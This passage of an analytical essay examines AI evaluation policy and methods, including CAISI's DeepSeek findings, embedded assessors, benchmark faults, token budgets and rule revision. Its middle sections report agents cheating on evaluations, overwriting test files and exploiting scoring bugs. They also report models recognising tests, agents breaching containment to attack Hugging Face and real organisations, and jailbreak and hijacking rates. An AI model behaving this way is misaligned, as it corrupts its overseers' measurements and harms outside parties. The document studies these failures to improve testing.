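| Performance | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
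| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The jailbreaking gap is far too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek had also released its models for anyone to download, so other researchers could repeat much of the work. DeepSeek's defenders would have had no tests to rerun if CAISI had written only that the models seemed insecure to its experts.

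Several other figures are harder to interpret. If DeepSeek's model solved 50 of 100 tasks, "20% more" could mean 60 or 70. NIST's announcement gives the hijacking result as a ratio without the underlying rates, and a rise from 1% to 12% would matter much less to a company than one from 8% to 96%. The cost comparison depends on which American model CAISI chose. The test of political content covered one government's narratives and did not measure misleading claims that American officials might favour.

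Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, attacked the evaluation in his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He pointed out that CAISI had not found spyware or a hidden back door in the models, and argued that it had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a threat to national security. The distinction matters to a buyer because a company that runs a downloaded model can add its own filters against malicious requests, but couldn't guard against a back door it didn't know about.

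Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a conclusion that went well beyond the scores, saying in the announcement that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so politicians had chosen the subject before testing began. CAISI has since assessed more Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

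The DeepSeek evaluation fits Porter's picture of a weak agency that needs numbers to be taken seriously, but it doesn't show an agency giving up discretion. CAISI chose the models, the benchmarks and the jailbreaking technique, and its announcement gave no score that would have counted as safe. In this, CAISI resembles the Corps before 1940, whose experts also produced figures using methods they chose themselves. An American minister also used the numbers offensively, to rank one country's models above another's. Commensuration explains that use better than Porter's account of officials on the defensive.

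### A weak regulator that chose open terms

The EU's Code of Practice is harder to explain with Porter's argument. The AI Office is small and new, and it faces companies that can afford years of litigation, so on his account it should want fixed numbers. Yet the drafters dropped their planned performance indicators and relied on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which the AI Office has to interpret case by case. Even the exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer", which depends on benchmark scores, allows an undefined "negligible" margin.

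The history of the Corps suggests that the AI Office may prefer open terms because it has faced little challenge so far. The Corps's figures went largely unchallenged until opponents with money and lawyers had a reason to contest them, and the Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. If a company takes it to court over an "inadequate" evaluation, the Office may come to want a number. Porter's thesis would be doubtful if the Office lost several such cases and still preferred open terms.

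Another possible explanation is that the companies, which took part in the drafting, objected to detailed requirements. The railroads, by contrast, wanted strict rules because they expected that dams would not meet them. Outsiders therefore push for numbers only when they think numbers will help them. The drafters also had no good numbers to choose from. An indicator such as "95% of attacks blocked" would have meant little without agreement on which attacks to try.

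### Assessors inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, AI companies have been trying out the other half of Porter's scheme, in which people rely on an expert's judgement. They are using *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a company and can see things it doesn't publish. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Benchmarks also can't measure risks that depend on a company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

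Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun to give a six-person team from METR "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish all the evidence about safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Assessors are supposed to read the unpublished evidence on the public's behalf. They need expertise and independence, and Anthropic takes independence to rule out owning shares in the company. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR team's reports but can't veto them.

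OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This review is close to Power's "control of control", though Transluce also plans to examine how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models.

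The assessors' freedom has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations.

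Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded assessors with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing those ties, but readers still have to decide how far to trust assessments by people who have them. An assessor has only its reputation, without the government authority that the Corps's engineers could rely on, and it needs the company's permission to do the work.

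### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what expert judgement can add to a score. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, where models act against their developer's intentions, was low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous report had called this risk "very low".

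Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

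This is like an inspector agreeing that nobody will drown in a swimming pool because it is nearly empty, not because the lifeguard is good. The conclusion holds today but will fail as the water rises. A form with a box for "risk level agreed: yes or no" would have recorded METR's agreement but left out its more important finding.

METR wrote that review before the new terms took effect, from the company's internal version of the report, and described it as "relatively lightweight". Its later work had much better access, but the public got to see less of what METR relied on:

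| Assessment | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| November 2026, AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact it, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

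In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but some of the evidence was redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists can't see that evidence, so they can't check whether they would interpret it differently.

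In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A threshold does little to resolve disagreement if the company and its assessor can interpret the same evidence differently.

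### What a number lets outsiders do

People who defend quantification can use the same risk report as an example. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" 40%, and that the evidence for each claim, taken alone, would lower someone's estimate from 50% to that figure. If the four lines of evidence are independent, together they lower it to about 3%. If all four depend on one assumption, for instance that a misaligned model would have given itself away by now, the chance may still be near 20%. Putting figures on the claims lets a critic see how much the conclusion depends on whether the lines of evidence are independent.

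The figures in this example are invented, however, and an official guess would be little better. Anthropic had few good measurements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed the company's February report, found that models had become too capable for most of the autonomy tests and that Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if those 16 were a random sample and all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed.

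Much of what people value in numbers comes from openness. Outsiders can no more check a score on a secret test than they can check a secret opinion, but they can find errors in a published transcript even if it has no score. Cotra therefore asks evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and judge the evaluators too. Otherwise, companies could choose friendly evaluators. METR can't fully meet this standard itself, as its November report shows.

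Evaluators can also make their judgement easier to check by demonstrating a fault. In October, METR reported in its list of updates that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can confirm a weakness by repeating the attack, even if it doesn't trust the people who found it. Finding no weaknesses would have been much weaker evidence about the system's security, because three weeks may not have been long enough.

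More than 60 years after the Corps's quarrels with the railroads began, the National Research Council advised the Corps to treat benefit-cost analysis as a primary source of information but not as the only criterion for approving a project. The council thought this would relieve the pressure on analysts to produce figures that were more precise than accurate. AI evaluators could follow the same advice by publishing their scores with a signed judgement that explains what the scores leave out.

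Fixed rules protect against favouritism in a way that openness can't replace. CAISI could announce its tests, and what counts as failing them, before it decides which models to evaluate. An American model that complied with 94% of malicious requests would then get the same verdict as a Chinese model that did the same.

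## How well is each written practice supported by evidence?

The official texts recommend many of the same practices for running tests, such as repeating trials and reading transcripts. Most of the published evidence for these practices shows that evaluators who skip them get wrong results. Less of it shows that following them corrects the results.

### Faults in published benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 benchmarks from research on machine learning and language processing. Nearly all of the articles presenting them had a weakness in at least one area. This is less serious than it sounds, because few articles would meet every item on a long checklist. If a list had 20 independent items and 90% of articles met each one, only 12% would meet them all. It is more worrying that only about half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark was valid. The review leaves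 out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the tests that matter most to governments.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how much such faults change scores. They wrote a checklist to test whether an agent needs the skill in question to solve the task, and whether a pass means that it solved the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven failed the first test, seven failed the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

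| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task that it is supposed to refuse | An empty agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that test their code | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Automatic checks vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
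| WebArena | Loose text matching, and a model judge that accepts empty answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Scores 28 points too low |

On the airline tasks, the empty agent beat a working agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Developers may have fixed some of these faults since 2025. But the errors are far larger than statistical margins of error, which would not have revealed them.

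The audit also contains a rare test of a remedy. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark still in development. Its scoring code counted one kind of attack as a success whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command never ran. Fixing the faults reduced the overestimation by 33 points, and security experts confirmed the result.

### Repeated trials

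The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft have since published a fuller version of their reliability study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 tasks from τ-bench. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

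The earlier finding that reliability was improving slowly still held with the newer models. Agents handled failing tools fairly well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The study measures consistency on one task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the earlier example, Agent A, which always solves the same tasks, gets 1, while Agent B, with its 70% chance on every task, would get 0.16 over many runs. With only five runs, B's expected score is 0.33, because the success rate in a few runs is often further from 50% than the true rate. Five runs are therefore enough to tell the two agents apart, but they make B look more consistent than it is.

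This is good evidence for repeating trials, but not for any particular number of trials. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks with one set-up each, and they warn that other set-ups could give different results.

### Transcripts and automated graders

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show that evaluators who look only at scores can miss errors in the tasks. They examined 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found errors in 25 of the tasks. Nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five tries, the benchmark's usual measure, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

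The doubling is weaker evidence of faulty tasks than it looks, because Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks is bound to raise the average. Stronger evidence comes from their checks of each task by hand and from another team's earlier audit, which found errors in 24 of the same 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that audit only after finishing their own.

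Transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the corrected tasks, but pushy customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

Critics can object that reading thousands of long transcripts requires a second AI model, which brings back the problem of unreliable graders. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, address this. Staff of the British and American institutes wrote the paper with researchers from METR, RAND, Princeton and elsewhere. In their procedure, an evaluator:

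1. defines the purpose of the analysis
2. organises the logs
3. reads some of them
4. narrows the question
5. builds a "scanner", a program or model that looks for a pattern
6. checks the scanner against human labels
7. uses the results

Their example is a search for refusals in a set of hacking tests. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories. The model's categories matched a researcher's labels on 99% of 400 transcripts.

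That result is excellent, but the task was easy. The researchers describe refusals as relatively objective, and one person supplied the labels. In the July 2025 joint test, the task was to judge whether an agent had behaved safely, and model judges' verdicts differed from people's in about a quarter of cases. The difference between the two results supports the official advice to check a model judge separately for each test.

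Dubois and colleagues write in their guide that much of what evaluators know about log analysis comes from "informal experiments and anecdotal experience". They list as open questions how many transcripts people should label and how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer.

### How much computing power to allow

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced some of the best evidence on elicitation by varying only the number of tokens an agent may use. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's own hacking tasks were solved only with at least 10 million tokens.

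The token limit has a greater effect on estimates of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For an 80% chance of success, the best models had a horizon on hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that would show what a strong model can do.

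The higher limit also made progress look about 60% faster for models released over the past year. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the low limit, it would double about every 2.9 months at that faster rate, and a government that had planned around 4.7 months would have much less time than it thought.

In the 2025 joint test, by contrast, doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. The results are compatible, because AISI found that newer models make better use of a large token budget. Extra tokens also didn't help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, possibly because an agent can run its code to check it but can't check medical advice in the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind these findings, warns that a cap on the number of turns or a timeout can also stop a score from rising before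 the model reaches its limit.

AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores at different token budgets. The evidence for this is strong, but following the recommendation is expensive. AISI estimates that a task that would take a person a week can use billions of tokens, and a small evaluator may not be able to afford that many.

### Models that exploit the test

A larger budget also gives an agent more opportunity to pass a task without solving it as intended. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) presents CAISI's work on this problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite examples from CAISI in which agents found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs and exploited bugs in scoring code.

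CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the model broke no stated rule. This definition suits measurement, because a score earned through a loophole is misleading whether or not the loophole was forbidden. The NIST write-up also describes a Scale AI test in which models looked up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate material, but the result shows that keeping questions out of training data is not enough if an agent can find them during the test.

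Britain's institute has since measured how often models try. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, with another AI model reading the transcripts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
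| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. All the rates are minimums, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. They measure attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results, and its staff review transcripts by hand to check.

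Asking the models could not replace that review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also of little help, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of cases.

Researchers disagree about whether the problem grows with ability. AISI saw no clear trend across its five models. NIST cites a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on tasks that researchers had made impossible to solve honestly. Cheating was the only way to pass those tasks, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

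In at least one case, cheating made a score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, this time with a 50% chance of success. The answer depended on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
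| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the agent, since it may have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success can credit the agent with a skill it lacks. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

For now, the main official advice is to look for cheating and make it harder. NIST recommends reviewing transcripts with AI tools, because spot checks can miss rare behaviour. CAISI also advises evaluators to close loopholes, state clear rules in the prompt and agree on which tools agents may use in each benchmark. These steps are sensible, but they depend on someone recognising the cheating.

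### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort a result without breaking any rule, by behaving differently when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to detect tests *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models for *EvalDetectBench*, with help from researchers at the British institute. They showed each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation.

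The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The score is how often a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. In each company's model family, the newest model scored highest.

These numbers depend heavily on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst models. On one set of transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the conversation's motive, but did so about nine times in ten when asked about the conversation's origin. Li and colleagues also point out that they asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or act on it if it does.

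If a model does behave differently when it classifies a run as a test, the error in the test result can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it classifies as real use and 1% of the runs it classifies as tests, and it classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It would then misbehave in 2.8% of test runs and 8.2% of runs in real use. Running more tests would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

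There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to this awareness changed a model's safety-related behaviour. Evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to run such experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

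The Network's guide and the EU Code mostly treat models' awareness of being tested as something to watch for. Dubois and colleagues provide a scanner for remarks about being tested, but list the best way to detect awareness as an open question. Evaluators can also remove obvious clues. In the safety benchmark AgentHarm, for example, error messages had revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Li and colleagues want evaluators to report how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Readers would then know when to be suspicious of a score, but not how far to adjust it.

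### Keeping the test contained

Making a test more realistic often means giving the agent real tools and an internet connection, which also makes the agent harder to contain. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The Decoder described the break-in as an attempt to obtain a benchmark's solution. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

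The same month, the British institute also had an incident, while its staff were testing what agents could do with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

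Two incidents are too few to tell how often containment fails. But both organisations had experience testing hacking ability, so other organisations can't assume they would do better. Containment also affects a test's accuracy, because an agent that can reach the scoring system can change or copy the answers. SWE-Lancer had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

Cutting off the internet would prevent an agent from looking up answers, but it could also lead evaluators to underestimate an agent that normally uses the web, and an artificial environment may be easier to recognise as a test. The EU Code favours both realistic tools and isolated environments, so evaluators have to decide how much realism to give up and how to check that the isolation will hold.

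### Evidence, research norms or neither

The evidence for using independent evaluators consists mostly of individual cases. METR, for example, found problems when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and in its October review of Anthropic's risk report. These cases don't show whether independent evaluators generally get more accurate results than a company's own staff. Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it warns the public not to treat the report as formal oversight.

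| Practice | Best evidence | Main gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials and uncertainty estimates | Statistical theory; inconsistent agents found by Rabanser and colleagues | How many runs a given test needs | Strong |
| Checking automated graders against people | Wide differences in accuracy between tasks; faulty judge found by Zhu and colleagues | How many answers people should check | Strong |
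| Reading transcripts | Faults in half of τ-bench's airline tasks, found by Kirgis and colleagues | How reliable scanners are on subtle behaviour | Strong |
| Elicitation | Large gains from bigger budgets, measured by AISI | When to stop adding computing power | Strong |
| Guarding against contaminated test data | Lower scores when models couldn't look up answers | How to measure overlap with training data | Moderate |
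| Realistic test conditions | Models can often tell tests from real use | Whether more realistic tests predict behaviour better | Weak |
| Independent evaluators | Individual cases | Comparison with companies' own results | Weak |

Evidence shows that skipping the first four practices can cause large errors. The research comes from a fairly small group of people. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton co-wrote the papers by Zhu, Rabanser, Kirgis, Dubois and their colleagues, and three of those four papers rely partly on τ-bench. British institute staff worked on three of the four and on EvalDetectBench, so an institute that helps write the official advice also produces much of the evidence for it. The faults are easy to verify, since anyone can run an empty agent on τ-bench.

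*General research norms* support the other three practices, as well as defining the construct first and publishing the method. Test data should be kept hidden for the same reason teachers keep exam questions from pupils, and neither precaution needs an experiment to justify it. Independent checks and realistic conditions are also good practice in most sciences. AI research has not yet shown how much each practice improves an evaluation, which evaluators need to know when they can't follow them all.

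Neither supports many of the exact figures in the official texts, such as the Network's 70 to 80% of items for tuning or the EU Code's 20 business days. The Code's minimum of five random transcripts per evaluation is also unsupported, although the case for reading transcripts is strong. There is no established procedure for scoring a run in which the model cheated, or for correcting a result when the model recognised the test.

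## How can written rules keep up when methods change?

Suppose that in early 2027 many evaluators use LockTest, a fictional benchmark of hacking tasks. On March 1, a researcher shows that wrong file names make a third of its tasks impossible. A model that could solve 60% of working tasks would therefore score only about 40%, so evaluators have been underestimating what models can do. Anyone can check the evidence, but official methods would still allow the test for weeks to years.

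The table compares five ways of letting a rule change. The comparison treats the last four texts as if they named LockTest, although the real texts mostly avoid naming tests.

| Device | Who can start a change | When the rule stops accepting LockTest | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference: "at least state-of-the-art" in the EU Code | Anyone with convincing evidence | Within weeks for new models | Low |
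| Fixed number in the AI Act | The Commission | Autumn 2027 at the earliest | High |
| Draft open to comment: NIST AI 800-2 | Anyone can comment, but NIST decides | No deadline, though evaluators can drop the test at once | Low, but the draft binds nobody |
| Technical specification: ISO/IEC 42119-2 | The committee or a national body | Early 2028 if the committee hurries, otherwise 2029 or later | High |
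| Scheduled review of the EU Code | The AI Office | Around the end of 2027 | Fairly high, if the schedule is fixed |

### What would happen to LockTest

The Code's *moving reference* needs no amendment. A company releasing a model in April 2027 could hardly claim that a test with a known fault was at the leading edge of research. Models already on the market are a harder case. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must reassess its safety framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is materially inadequate. A company that released a model in January 2027 and decided the fault was not material could wait until January 2028 to reassess.

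The Code makes such a decision harder to defend by requiring the company to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case for release. A company that had listed "a serious fault in our main hacking test" would have to explain why this fault didn't count. But nobody announces when a method stops being state of the art, so the company can't know in advance whether the AI Office will accept a repaired LockTest or expect something better.

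A *fixed number* has the opposite problem. Article 51 of the AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission change the computation threshold and add benchmarks by *delegated act*, which updates details without a new law. Suppose the Commission had added a rule that any model solving half of LockTest's tasks has "high-impact capabilities". The model that scores 40% would fall below that threshold, although it could solve 60% of working tasks. To correct the rule, the Commission would need another delegated act. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. If drafting also took three months, the faulty rule would stay in force until September or December.

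The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In their statement of July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to use its power to update the threshold. The amended Act of July 2026 still has the same figure.

With a *draft open to comment*, the researcher could write to NIST. But the comment period for AI 800-2 lasted only two months, and eight months later NIST had not published a final version. Evaluators don't have to wait, because the guidance is voluntary. However, if a buyer has copied the draft into a contract, the supplier may have to keep running LockTest until both sides agree to change the contract.

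ISO's rules require a technical specification to be reviewed within three years, compared with five for a full International Standard. National bodies then have 20 weeks to vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the specification. ISO recommends confirming it only once, which would limit its life to about six years. ISO and IEC published the technical specification 42119-2 in November 2025, so its first review is due by November 2028 and the vote would end around April 2029. A committee can start a revision earlier, but the final ballot and publication of 42119-2 took about five months. At that pace, a correction begun in March 2027 that took six months to draft would appear in early 2028.

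42119-2 describes kinds of tests rather than particular benchmarks, so it would need no correction. But a laboratory could follow it and still use LockTest.

*Scheduled review* of the Code is still mostly a proposal. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge, but sets no interval. The chairs recommended a regular cycle, "such as every 2 years". If the two years ran from July 2025, a review would begin four months after the researcher's discovery. The original drafting took nine months, and the chairs thought a review could be less thorough, so LockTest might be removed by the end of 2027. If she had found the fault just after a review, LockTest could have stayed until 2029. The chairs also wanted emergency updates with immediate effect, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases", and one bad benchmark probably wouldn't qualify.

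The Act's own reviews are slower. The Commission must report by August 2028 on matters that include the standards adopted under the Act, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It must repeat both reports every four years. These reviews may improve the system for making rules, but they are far too infrequent to deal with a faulty test.

The AI Office could make the moving reference more predictable by publishing dated guidance. In April 2027, for example, it could announce that LockTest was no longer acceptable and give companies 30 days to replace it. The chairs asked for continuing guidance of this kind. They also asked for a unit to follow technical developments, because urgent deadlines left no one on the Office's staff free to do so.

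A future harmonised standard could make the system slower again. Under Article 55, companies may rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published". If that standard named LockTest, a company that used the test would have a presumption of conformity even after researchers had rejected it, at least until the Commission acted. The Article would still require protocols "reflecting the state of the art", so the company and the regulator could disagree about which part of the law took priority.

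### Should officials write methods down early?

Waiting is one way to avoid writing a bad method into the rules. Supporters of early rules reply that waiting causes problems too, including scores that nobody can compare. This argument is part of Singapore's case for ISO/IEC 42119-8, and the gaps between the institutes' scores in the joint test of November 2024 support it. Critics can answer that institutes that share a method also share its faults. If every institute used LockTest, for example, their scores would agree but would all be too low.

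Early rules could also help independent evaluators find customers. If tests were portable, as Paskov and colleagues wanted, a small laboratory could sell one test to five companies, where it might now have to build five tests. This matters in Europe because the Code excuses a company from external evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. However, a market built around one protocol may attract people who can follow it but wouldn't notice the wrong file names.

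The third argument is that a rule keeps practice from falling below a minimum. CSET described the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard, and the chairs hope it will be a starting point for global standards. Critics could cite even an imperfect rule. Without one, a company can answer them by pointing out that no standards exist, as OpenAI did when criticized over its embedded assessors.

The main argument against early rules is that they can make immature methods hard to replace. Lee Cronbach's committee on psychological tests worried about this in 1954, and the Uniform Guidelines later showed how long a dated method can stay in official rules. In AI testing, a rule can become outdated much faster. After the joint test of July 2025, a committee could reasonably have set a standard limit of 2.5 million tokens for agents. The British institute's results a year later showed that this limit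 would have hidden most of what the best models could do.

Supporters can reply that the committee should have written a different kind of rule, such as one requiring evaluators to try several limits and report how the score changes. That rule would still have been usable at the end of the year, but it would have made results harder to compare, because two laboratories might have tried different limits.

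Software testers in the "Stop 29119" campaign objected that standards reward paperwork. A company could document its use of LockTest perfectly without anyone reading a transcript. Stuart Reid replied for the working group that nobody had to use the standard, but that reply is weaker when a law or contract refers to the standard. A better safeguard is to require evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as transcripts that an inspector chooses at random.

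The campaign also raised the question of whether standards restrict competition. If proving compliance costs €300,000, that is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €1 billion, but 6% for one with €5 million. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which the small-business group SBS published with two other associations in December, calls for stronger representation of small firms in European standardisation.

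The cost argument is weaker for the most capable models, since few small companies can afford to train one. The Code also lets small signatories give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help. The argument is stronger for high-risk systems, such as a recruitment tool from a firm with 20 employees.

The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. A rule to report a margin of error or keep transcripts will probably still be sound in five years, so there is little reason to delay it, but a rule that names a benchmark or sets a token limit may be out of date before the committee approves it.

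### If a code or standard is missing or inadequate

The AI Act gives the Commission two ways to write the rules itself. One is Article 56, which lets it adopt *common rules* for general-purpose models if the AI Office finds a code of practice inadequate. The Commission has accepted the present Code, so the Office would first have to change its assessment. Because the provision opens with a deadline of August 2, 2025 for finishing a code, a company might argue that the power does not cover a code that becomes inadequate after that date.

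The other way is to adopt *common specifications*, technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 41*, the Commission must first have asked the European standards bodies for a standard. It can then adopt specifications if they refuse, miss the deadline, or deliver something that doesn't match the request or doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none likely within a reasonable time. Once a harmonised standard appears, the Commission must repeal any specifications the standard covers.

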